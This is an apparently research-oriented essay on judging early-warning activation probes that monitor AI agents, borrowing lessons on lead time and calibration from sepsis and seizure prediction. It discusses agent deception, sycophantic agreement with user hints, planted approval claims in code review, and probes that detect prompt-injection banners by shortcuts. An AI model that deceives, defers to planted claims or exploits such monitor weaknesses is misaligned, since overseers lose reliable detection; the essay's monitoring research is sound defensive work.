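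Medicine has the same difficulty with conditions that develop gradually. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) suggest having reviewers judge a patient's record at successive times, using only what was visible at each time. The onset lies between the last time they judged that nothing was wrong and the first time they judged that something was. Suppose reviewers of an agent's transcript see no deception through action 6 but do see it by action 9. An alarm at action 5 is a warning, one at action 10 is a detection, and one at action 8 could be either. This method finds when misbehavior becomes recognizable, which can be later than the onset PREWARN uses, because PREWARN identifies the first token of the failure in hindsight.

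### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

An alert can also come before the official onset without giving anyone new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (common steps when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria.

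Kamran and colleagues took a patient's highest score before each of three cutoff times. The detection rate and positive predictive value are for the hospital's own alert threshold.

| Scores included | AUROC | Detection rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

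The last positive predictive value is about the same as the base rate of 4.9%, so an alert before clinicians acted gave almost no information about who would develop sepsis. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so part of its earlier success probably came from clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

Some of the drop has other causes. Less information is available early in a stay, and the AUROC of a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The way patients were scored may have contributed too. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so had far more time to reach a high score. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested another model on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin and found that giving both groups comparable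 observation periods raised the AUROC of patients' highest scores by 0.08.

Newer models may do better. Yang and colleagues report that the AUROC of an updated Epic model fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first relevant order. They warn against treating such a difference as a measure of what clinicians' judgment contributed, because an earlier cutoff also changes which patients and scores are compared. The order is also only a proxy for clinicians' suspicion, and they may have suspected a problem earlier.

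An alarm that comes before the official onset may still be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey that used descriptions of real cases to ask 153 clinicians when treatment should begin. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before onset under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition. An alert five hours before that onset would count as early, but it would come two hours after the clinicians' average starting time. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent would be to count an alarm as early because it precedes a forbidden action, even though the agent has already announced the action in text that another monitor reads.

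### Predicting seizures, and the role of chance

Epilepsy researchers faced a version of this problem more than twenty years ago. Some had claimed they could predict seizures at least 20 minutes ahead, and perhaps as much as 90, from recordings of brain activity. But most had tested their methods on a few short recordings made before seizures, with little or no data from other times, so nobody knew how often the methods would raise false alarms.

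Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003), in *The seizure prediction characteristic*, proposed evaluating the detection rate as a function of three quantities:

- The maximum false prediction rate is the number of false alarms per hour that patients can tolerate.
- The seizure prediction horizon is the minimum time between the alarm and the start of the period in which the seizure is expected.
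- The seizure occurrence period is the length of that period.

With a horizon of one minute and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, a prediction is correct only if the seizure begins between 1 and 31 minutes after the alarm. A seizure 20 seconds after the alarm doesn't count, because the patient had too little time to react.

The occurrence period matters because a long one makes it easy to be right by luck. If alarms come at random at a rate of F per hour, and the occurrence period lasts T hours, the chance of correctly predicting a seizure is

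1 − e^(−F × T)

With one false alarm per hour and an occurrence period of 50 minutes, random alarms predict 57% of seizures, and alarms at regular intervals predict 83%. Similarly, if any alarm in the previous twenty actions counted as correct, random alarms on 5% of an agent's actions (the rate in the earlier example) would "predict" 64% of misbehavior.

Winterhalder and colleagues tested one published method on 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients, who had 88 seizures. They used a horizon of 5 seconds and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, and allowed between 1 and 3.6 false alarms a day. The method predicted 21 to 42% of seizures. The formula gives about 2 to 7% for random alarms, so the method did better than chance, but it was far from ready for use. The patients were in hospital on reduced medication, which made seizures unusually frequent. Such patients have about three seizures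 a month at home, so with 3.6 false alarms a day, 97% of alarms would be false even if the method predicted every seizure.

A long occurrence period also burdens the patient, who has to spend all of it expecting a seizure. Schelter and colleagues therefore estimate the "false warning time", the share of time a patient spends waiting for a seizure that never comes. A comparable measure for an AI agent would be the share of its working time spent paused or restricted because of false alarms.

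### How much lead is enough?

How early an alarm must come depends on the intervention that follows it. Winterhalder and colleagues estimate that an implanted device might need only a few seconds of warning to control a seizure, while a patient needs at least tens of seconds to get out of danger. If a language model keeps running after the alarm, the minimum lead in tokens is its generation speed multiplied by the time the intervention takes.

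An automatic stop can take effect within a few tokens, so even a short lead is enough. Human review needs a longer one. If a model generates 50 tokens per second, the Apertus probe's median lead of 172 tokens lasts 3.4 seconds. A reviewer who needs two minutes would need a lead of 6,000 tokens, which is longer than any response in the PREWARN tests.

The operator could instead pause the model at each alarm. Any positive lead time would then be enough, but every false alarm would cause a delay. In the running example, a two-minute pause for each of the 999 false alarms would add up to about 33 hours of waiting and take up the same amount of reviewers' time.

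Resampling, where the system discards some text and generates it again, can also work after onset, as long as the text hasn't reached a user or triggered an action. The alarm then only has to come before the harm becomes irreversible. An agent may begin writing a command to delete files well before the system executes it, and an alarm in between still comes in time. If each token goes straight to the user, an alarm after onset comes too late for resampling.

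Late alarms do especially little harm when the misbehavior is a repetition loop. The Mistral probe's median alarm came 108 tokens into a loop that would typically have continued for almost 3,700, so stopping there would avoid about 97% of the wasted text. An alarm 108 tokens after an agent has leaked a password may be worth very little. Alarm timing alone doesn't show whether any of these interventions leads to a better outcome.

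### AUROCs at different horizons

Events are usually easier to predict when they are close, so an AUROC means little without its horizon. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy* shows this with a single sepsis model, whose hourly scores were used to predict whether sepsis would begin within a given number of hours. On US data, the AUROC was 0.84 with a six-hour horizon and 0.87 with a one-hour horizon. Only the labels had changed. A score three hours before onset counts as a positive case with the six-hour horizon but a negative case with the one-hour horizon.

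The AUROC also depends on how predictions are sampled. On the Berlin data, it was 0.67 when the test included every hourly score and 0.61 when it used one score per patient, six hours before the end of the observation period. If one paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a probe ten tokens before onset and another reports 0.80 at a thousand tokens, the second probe could easily be better. To compare them, researchers would have to test both on the same cases at the same horizon. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies with internal AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.97 but did not pool the results, partly because the prediction horizons differed.

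A very long lead can be suspicious. The sepsis study included horizons of up to 100 hours as a check, although alerts more than 12 hours ahead are unlikely to be clinically useful. The AUROC stayed high on the US data but fell toward chance in Berlin, which suggests the model may have learned general signs of poor health or habits of the original hospital.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that a detector based on hidden states (activations) gave warnings about 1,500 tokens before repetition began. PREWARN's lead was 172 tokens. De Negri and colleagues point out that the *Circular Reasoning* detector had a false-alarm rate between 24 and 34% and caught 64 to 76% of loops before they started. The two lead times are also hard to compare directly because the detector's tests used different models, a different definition of onset and equal numbers of looping and normal responses.

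PREWARN's more elaborate probes flagged many tokens more than a thousand tokens before looping began. On Apertus, they flagged these early tokens more often than they flagged tokens in healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions, so they may have identified responses that were likely to fail. On Llama, the probes flagged healthy responses just as often once those responses had run long enough, so the early flags may partly have reflected response length.

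## Can a score of 0.9 be read as a 90% risk?

A score of 0.9 usually can't be read as a 90% risk. A probe's score looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but it may not match how often misbehavior follows. If a well-calibrated predictor assigns a 10% risk to each of 1,000 runs, about 100 of them should misbehave.

AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank the runs. For example, if two predictors sort 10,000 agent runs into the same three groups and rank those groups in the same order, they have the same AUROC even if they assign the groups different risks.

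| Runs in group | Runs that misbehave | Risk stated by predictor A | Risk stated by predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 7,000 | 70 | 1% | 0.1% |

Both predictors have an AUROC of 0.81. Predictor A's predicted risk matches the true risk in every group, while predictor B's is a tenth of the true risk. If the operator stops every run with a predicted risk of 10% or more, they will stop 1,000 runs using predictor A, including 200 of the 370 that would misbehave, and none using predictor B.

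This has happened in medicine. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice as many as the 110 selected by QRISK2.

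### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the share of cases in which the event occurs.
- Weak calibration: the predictions are also, on average, neither too extreme (too close to 0 and 1) nor too cautious (too close to the base rate).
- Moderate calibration: among cases with a predicted risk of 10%, the event occurs in 10%, and likewise for every other predicted risk.
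- Strong calibration: the predicted risk is correct for every combination of inputs. For a probe, that means every possible activation vector.

A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% risk only if the predictor is moderately calibrated, meaning that about 90% of runs scored 0.9 involve misbehavior. Strong calibration, which requires predicted and actual risk to match for every combination of inputs, is unachievable in practice. Moderate calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful, because one that gives every run the base rate is moderately calibrated but can't distinguish runs that involve misbehavior from those that don't.

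Statisticians check weak calibration with two numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. Both come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the prediction. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For a linear probe, the logit of the score is simply z, the weighted sum that the probe computes before applying the logistic function. The two regressions, fitted to the test data, are

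log-odds of misbehavior = a + z

log-odds of misbehavior = a′ + b × z

The calibration intercept is a in the first equation, where the coefficient of z is fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high overall. With an intercept of −1, the real odds are the predicted odds multiplied by e^(−1), or about 0.37. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the real odds would be about 3.3 and the real risk about 77%.

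The calibration slope is b in the second equation, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a′ equal to 0, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of 75%, and a score of 0.1 to a risk of 25%. Overfitting is a common cause, because an overfitted predictor has fitted noise in its training data as if it were signal. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training cases could easily overfit.

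ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model from the first section, had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 in the test by Van Calster and colleagues. Its predictions had about the right spread but were too low. An intercept of 0.81 means the real odds were 2.25 times the predicted odds, so when the model predicted a 10% risk, the real risk was roughly 20%.

Testing a probe on a random part of its own dataset reveals little about mean calibration. The average prediction will almost automatically match the event rate in that part, because the training data had the same event rate. An informative test needs data from another source.

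### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If a predictor has perfect moderate calibration, its curve follows the diagonal. The predictor underestimates risk where the curve is above the diagonal and overestimates it where the curve is below. If the predictions are too extreme, the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

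Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. For small datasets, they consider it defensible to calculate only the intercept and slope. Gao's AgentDojo test had 38 cases with a harmful attempt, and the PREWARN test on Apertus had 116 loops, so neither had enough data for a reliable curve.

Machine learning papers often replace the plot with one number, the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of cases per bin. Because the differences are absolute, the result doesn't show whether a probe overestimates or underestimates the risk. If 20% of runs misbehave, a probe that outputs 30% for every run has an error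 of 0.10, and so does a probe that outputs 10%. The first would cause needless interventions, while the second would let dangerous runs through.

Expected calibration error is also easy to misread when misbehavior is rare. In the running example, 100 of 100,000 runs misbehave, so a predictor that outputs zero for every run has an error of only 0.001.

Better ranking can come with worse calibration. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests predictors of language models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. Of those tested, the predictor that combined hidden states (activations) with other features had the highest AUROC but also the highest expected calibration error, 0.171. A predictor based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, had an error of 0.091.

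### Correcting for the base rate

Researchers often train probes on balanced data, with equal numbers of good and bad cases. This is convenient, but it teaches the probe that half of all cases are bad. If the base rate is different in deployment, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (deployment base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose a probe is well calibrated on its balanced training data, where the base-rate odds are 1, and it gives a run a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9. At a deployment base rate of 0.1%, the base-rate odds are 1/999, or about 0.001. The run's odds of misbehavior are then about 9 × 0.001 = 0.009, a risk of about 0.9%.

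| Score from the balanced probe | Risk at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

On the logit scale, the correction subtracts 6.9 from every z. This doesn't change the ranking, the AUROC or the calibration slope. Without the correction, the calibration intercept would be −6.9.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this effect with data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, about 20% of them malignant. They trained models on the original data and on data they had balanced artificially, either by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or creating synthetic malignant ones. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. The calibration intercept was close to 0 for models trained on the original data, but between −1.32 and −1.50 for those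 trained on balanced data. The formula predicts about −1.4 for a change from 50% to 20%, so the base rate explains nearly all of the error. Balancing did raise the detection rate at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold of the original model had a similar effect.

The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. Within misbehaving runs, and within well-behaved runs, activations must have the same distribution in deployment as in training. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change prior probability shift, and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the risk for any given input stays the same.

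Applying the correction to a covariate shift makes good predictions worse. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of tasks that give it administrator access and in 0.1% of other tasks, and a probe predicts both risks correctly. If the share of administrator tasks rises from 1% to 10%, the base rate rises from 0.2% to 1.1%. The probe's predictions are still correct, but the correction would raise its prediction for administrator tasks from 10% to 38%.

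Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the assumption suits many diagnostic problems, where an underlying condition produces the features that doctors observe. They say other methods are needed when the features influence the outcome, as in many problems that involve the time until an event. An early warning forecasts what an agent will do later, so it may well belong to this second type.

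Often other things change along with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of coronary artery disease. The disease was present in 31% of the patients used to develop the model and 44% of the patients in Innsbruck on whom other researchers tested it. If only the base rate had changed, the model would have underestimated risk, with an intercept of about +0.56. Instead it overestimated risk, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Correcting for the base rate would have raised predictions that were already too high.

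The correction also needs an estimate of the deployment base rate. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examines these shifts across 30 medical image classification tasks, recommends a workflow that starts with this estimate. For rare misbehavior, the estimate may be very uncertain. If the true base rate is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the score of 0.9 means a risk of 0.09%.

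Testing at a realistic base rate at least exposes the problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which eleven teams built detectors for early cancer in images of the esophagus. The organizers tested the detectors with 100 normal images for every image with cancer. Several detectors ranked the images well, but most had a low positive predictive value.

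### Calibration of high-stakes probes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on how well activation probes are calibrated. It is also the source of the Models Under Pressure setting in Gao's audit. Its probes classify whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that the model's output could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice.

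"Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes" used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 synthetic training examples, and trained probes on the activations of one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. It tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and attempts to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o also labeled the test data. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, which is impressive for probes trained only on synthetic text, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best one detected only 43% of high-stakes cases.

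The calibration curves were mostly above the diagonal, so the probes systematically underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. The error varied a lot between datasets and was particularly large for the mental health data, where the AUROC was also relatively low. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the probes hadn't properly learned what high stakes meant there. Calibration also looked poor on a set of medical dialogues, but that set had only 86 test cases, so the curve was probably noisy.

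These curves don't show how well calibrated the probes would be in real use. McKenzie and colleagues balanced each test set so that half of the cases were high-stakes. Suppose 80% of the cases with a score of 0.6 in such a set are high-stakes, which makes the score too low. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes and nothing else changed, the risk at that score would be 3.9%, and the score would be far too high. McKenzie and colleagues also removed cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, for which a well-calibrated probe should give middling scores.

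Still, they published the curves, which many medical researchers don't do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, Yapıcı (2026) could confirm a calibration assessment in only 27 of 172 publications on AI for joint replacement.

When a probe is applied to new data, its calibration can worsen more than its ranking. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested probes trained to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. On the model Qwen3-4B, probes trained in English ranked problems in nine other languages nearly as well as probes trained in each language, with an average AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.758. But their expected calibration error was four times as high, at 0.125 compared with 0.031.

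Different base rates probably explain part of this, since Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili. Rescaling the scores with one formula for all nine languages reduced the error only to 0.099, which makes sense if each language needs its own correction.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction methods turn any score into a decision rule with a guaranteed error rate, even if the score is badly calibrated. To limit false alarms to 5%, for example, an operator could score 99 well-behaved runs and then flag only new runs that score above the fifth-highest. If a new well-behaved run is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, it has a 5% chance of being among the top five, and so at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. An extension, conformal risk control, similarly limits other average losses,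 such as the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor misses.

The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the 99 runs. Any one threshold may do worse, which is why Gao used the stricter rule described earlier.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all types of cases. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor using only visible information had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall at the 5% budget, but 14.3% on the Slack tasks. There were only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the 14.3% is a very rough estimate. But even a valid guarantee for the overall rate would allow false alarms to be concentrated in one type of task. The guarantee also no longer holds if deployment differs from the data used to set the threshold, because the runs are then no longer exchangeable.

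The false-alarm rate alone does not give the risk for an individual run, which also depends on the detection rate and the base rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detection rate of 80% and a base rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of alarms are correct. Papers on conformal prediction often call the reserved runs a "calibration set", which is misleading because the procedure does not make a score of 0.9 mean a 90% risk.

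### When ranking is enough

One could argue that a monitor's scores needn't be probabilities, because it only has to rank the worst runs highest or put them on the right side of a threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues take roughly this view in a post about their study. They say poor calibration isn't necessarily a problem for filtering, but would need correcting for decisions that affect users.

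With a fixed review quota, only the ranking of the scores affects which runs are reviewed. If a team reviews the 100 highest-scoring runs each day, any rescaling that preserves the ranking selects the same 100 runs. But the team can't tell from the quota whether 100 reviews are enough, and it will still review 100 runs if misbehavior becomes ten times as common.

Acting on a single threshold requires very little calibration. Flores and colleagues point out that runs above the threshold only need to have a risk above the operator's limit, and runs below it a risk below that limit. An operator can therefore correct for a new base rate by moving the threshold instead of rescaling every score. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also notes that the two corrections are equivalent. If the base rate is 0.1% and the operator of the balanced probe wants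 to act at a 10% risk, the threshold would be a score of 0.991.

A threshold that justified an automatic shutdown on the test data may no longer justify one in deployment, where the base rate is different. If only the base rate has changed, the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, so the number of false alarms may still be manageable. But a run that just crosses a threshold of 0.9 now has a risk of 0.9% instead of 90%.

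Combining monitors also requires comparable scores. Suppose a probe calibrated for deployment scores one run 0.3, and a probe trained on balanced data scores another run 0.9. A reviewer who starts with the highest score would choose the second run, although its risk is 0.9% and the first run's is 30%.

McKenzie and colleagues faced this problem when they combined probes with a larger language model. Their system sent the larger model the cases where the probe's score was most uncertain, then averaged the two scores. Because the probes were imperfectly calibrated, they couldn't assume that the most uncertain cases had scores near 0.5, so they chose the cases nearest the median score. This is reasonable for balanced data. If high-stakes cases were rare, though, nearly all the cases near the median would be low-stakes, and the system would send those to the larger model. They do not recommend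 this selection rule for deployment.

Paganelli and colleagues tested how much it matters in practice that scores aren't comparable between models, using probes to choose which of eight model configurations should answer each problem. With English-trained probes, the chosen models solved 80.8% of the problems. Rescaling the scores, which changed the comparisons between models but not the ranking of problems for each model, raised the success rate to 85.0%. Some of this gain came from choosing more expensive models, since the savings relative to always using the strongest one fell from 33.7% to 10.8%. With probes trained on all the languages, the chosen models solved 86.6% of the problems and saved 13.0%. Across a range of tradeoffs between success and cost, rescaling closed only about a quarter of the gap between the English-trained and multilingual probes, so better ranking of the problems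 also mattered.

Calibration matters most when an operator has to weigh false alarms against missed misbehavior. An operator who would accept nine false alarms for each true one should act once the risk reaches 10%. The operator can only apply that rule, or calculate net benefit from the predicted risks, if a predicted 10% is close to the true risk. If the operator isn't sure where between 5% and 20% to set the threshold, the predictor has to be well calibrated over that whole range. It doesn't have to be accurate about whether a risk is 60% or 90%, because the operator would act either way.

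## Does reading activations add anything to reading the text?

A new medical marker is worth measuring only if it improves on what doctors already know. A blood test that predicts heart attacks well may still be useless if age, blood pressure and smoking predict them equally well. For a probe, the information already available is the text: the prompt, any tool outputs, and whatever the model has written so far. Gao found that activations improved on a predictor based on visible information in two of four settings, so whether they add anything seems to depend on the task.

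### How to test for added value

Separate AUROCs for a text monitor and a probe don't show whether the probe adds anything, because the two may catch the same cases or different ones. Suppose the text monitor detects 60 of 100 misbehaving runs and the probe detects 50. If all of the probe's 50 are among the text monitor's 60, the probe adds nothing. If only 20 of them are, the two together detect 90. But if each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pair may have a rate of up to 2%, so the fair comparison is with the text monitor alone at a threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate as the pair.

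Researchers should compare the AUROCs of the probe and a strong text monitor on the same cases and at the same horizon. If the probe scores an agent just before its sixth action, the text monitor should read everything up to that point, not only the user's request. Researchers should also report a confidence interval for the difference between the AUROCs. It is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest, because chance variation in the sample of cases affects both AUROCs similarly.

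Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. Their probe predicted whether a finished chain of reasoning had led to the right answer. The text baseline was a classifier that used eleven features of the same reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared. They decided beforehand that the probe's AUROC had to exceed the baseline's by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. On the larger model, the probe scored 0.81 and the baseline 0.77. The probe did better by 0.036 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.040), which was less than the required margin.

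The result depended on the strength of the baseline. The probe would have passed easily against a simpler classifier that used the same eleven features and had an AUROC of 0.74. A language model that read the whole chain of reasoning might have narrowed the gap further.

Sometimes a baseline can match a probe without using the text at all. Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the step at which the reasoning became unrecoverable, meaning that fresh attempts from there almost never reached the right answer. On the smaller model, the probe came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through. An average of five probes did slightly better than the rule in one of two versions, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels hid some of the signal.

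### What the text contains in principle

For a fixed model, the activations are a function of the tokens it has processed. If x is the text and f is the model's computation up to some layer, the activations are h = f(x). A probe's score g(h) is then g(f(x)), which is also a function of the text. For any outcome Y,

P(Y | x, h) = P(Y | x)

An ideal reader who has the full text and knows the model's weights loses nothing by ignoring the activations, because they could compute them by running the model on the text. This holds even if the model's next tokens are sampled randomly, since the current activations don't contain the results of later sampling.

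The argument holds only if whoever reads the text sees everything the model processed. If a company's text monitor can't see the system prompt or the model's private reasoning, the activations may carry information that the monitor lacks. The argument also fails if someone has altered the activations directly.

Even where the text determines the activations, information may be harder to extract from the text. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes computation. Similarly, activations may already contain the result of a computation that a text monitor would have to repeat.

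The clearest practical advantage of reading activations is that it takes far less computation than reading the text with a second model. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to process a token, while a linear probe on 4,096 activations needs about 8,000. A text monitor the same size as the model roughly doubles the computation for everything it reads. The probe's score is also ready as soon as the model has processed the token.

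Probes need labeled examples, however, while a language model can judge a transcript without any. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared the two approaches on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were all diagnostic and included detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. Asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data. When extra computation was available, they recommended combining the two by adding a question about the passage and training a probe on the activations that follow. This method needed fewer labeled examples than an ordinary probe, but the model has to process the passage again, which uses up most of the computation that a probe saves.

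### Original activations compared with a rerun

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the run in which the behavior occurred, or can use activations from putting a similar transcript through the same model afterwards.

In Oldfield and colleagues' main task, a model read a forum post whose author wanted to know if they had behaved badly. It answered with a single token, with written reasoning turned off, once without a hint and once with a hint in which the user gave an opinion. They kept the cases where the model agreed with the hint, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. So in every transcript, the user gave an opinion and the model agreed. In a second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change that came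 with a planted claim that a human had already approved it. The monitor had to predict whether an agent that accepted the change would have rejected it without the claim.

The monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a set of small trained additions to the model, switched on only after the run ended. It could use the model's stored computations for every earlier token. As a check, the researchers added a random vector to the activations with either a positive or a negative sign. The monitors could identify the sign, which the text did not reveal.

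One monitor used the original run. Three controls used altered reruns, and each had its own monitor, trained and tested on that type of rerun:

- Paraphrased: another model reworded the post.
- Serialized: the words stayed the same, but the whole conversation appeared inside one user message.
- System-prompted: the conversation stayed the same, but a new system prompt described it as a replay.

The table gives AUROCs for the forum task. The answer margin is the difference in log-probability between the model's two possible answers in the original run, so it requires no training.

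| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run beat the strongest control by 0.004 to 0.014 AUROC, and the 95% interval excluded zero for every model except Gemma-4-12B. In the code-review task, which used only the two smaller models, the gains were 0.011 and 0.009. Even the largest gain is small, but it removes roughly 30% of the remaining ranking errors because the AUROCs are already so high.

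The benefit was often larger when the exact wording mattered. In about one in seven test cases, paraphrasing the post changed the answer the model gave without the hint. Every monitor did worse on these cases than on the rest, and the AUROC of the answer margin was up to 0.275 lower. The monitor using the original run did best on these cases for all four models.

This experiment shows only that a rerun is nearly as informative as the original. It doesn't compare activations with text, because all three controls also use activations. Oldfield and colleagues obtained even their "original" activations by replaying the exact tokens, and found almost no difference from live ones, as the information argument predicts. An operator who keeps the transcripts and the model's weights can therefore compute the activations later.

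*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tests predictions about whether a specific edit to a prompt changes a model's behavior. A claimed effect counts as true if the edit shifted the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was at most 15. Oldfield and colleagues report that methods with access to activations did no better on this test than methods without it.

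The part of their study closest to early warning used runs in which the model hadn't seen the hint. The monitor was then given the hint and had to predict whether it would have changed the model's answer. The original run helped with this prediction too, at least on Qwen3-14B, the only model they tested this way. But the model had already answered, and the monitor knew exactly which hint to consider. Someone supervising an agent usually doesn't know in advance what might set off misbehavior.

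### Shortcuts

A probe can have a high AUROC because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the label in the researchers' data but isn't the property they meant to measure. If every deceptive transcript in a dataset comes from a role-play about insider trading, a probe may learn to recognize finance instead of deception. Randomly splitting the dataset won't reveal this, because the shortcut works in both the training and test sets.

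One researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it, and got an AUROC of 1.00. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while removing a random passage of the same length barely changed it. The researcher concluded that the probe tracked the prompt text rather than the model's belief. The test doesn't fully establish this, because the tag was also how the model could infer that it was being monitored. Removing it presumably also removed the belief, in which case even a perfect probe for the belief would have dropped to 0.50. A better test would convey the same fact in different words, or keep the tag and tell the model that it no longer means anything.

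Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used more informative controls. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to detect prompt injections (malicious instructions planted where an agent will read them) in recorded web-browsing tasks. On a test set of 20 tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 when the instructions appeared in a banner on the screenshot. They then changed the banner's content but not its position or size, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

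| Banner | AUROC against steps with no banner | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe mostly detected the presence of a banner with writing on it. It may also have responded somewhat to the meaning of the text, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, but those pairs used only five different harmless instructions. The scrambled-text result is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.65.

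The probes had an AUROC of 0.705 for injections hidden in the page's underlying text and 0.771 for those in tool outputs. A classifier using four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than the clean version, scored 1.000 on both. No operator could use that classifier, because a real prompt has no clean version to compare with, but its score shows that the attacks differed from the clean prompts in length as well as content. When Li and colleagues compared the malicious text with harmless text of about the same length, the probes tended to score the harmless text higher.

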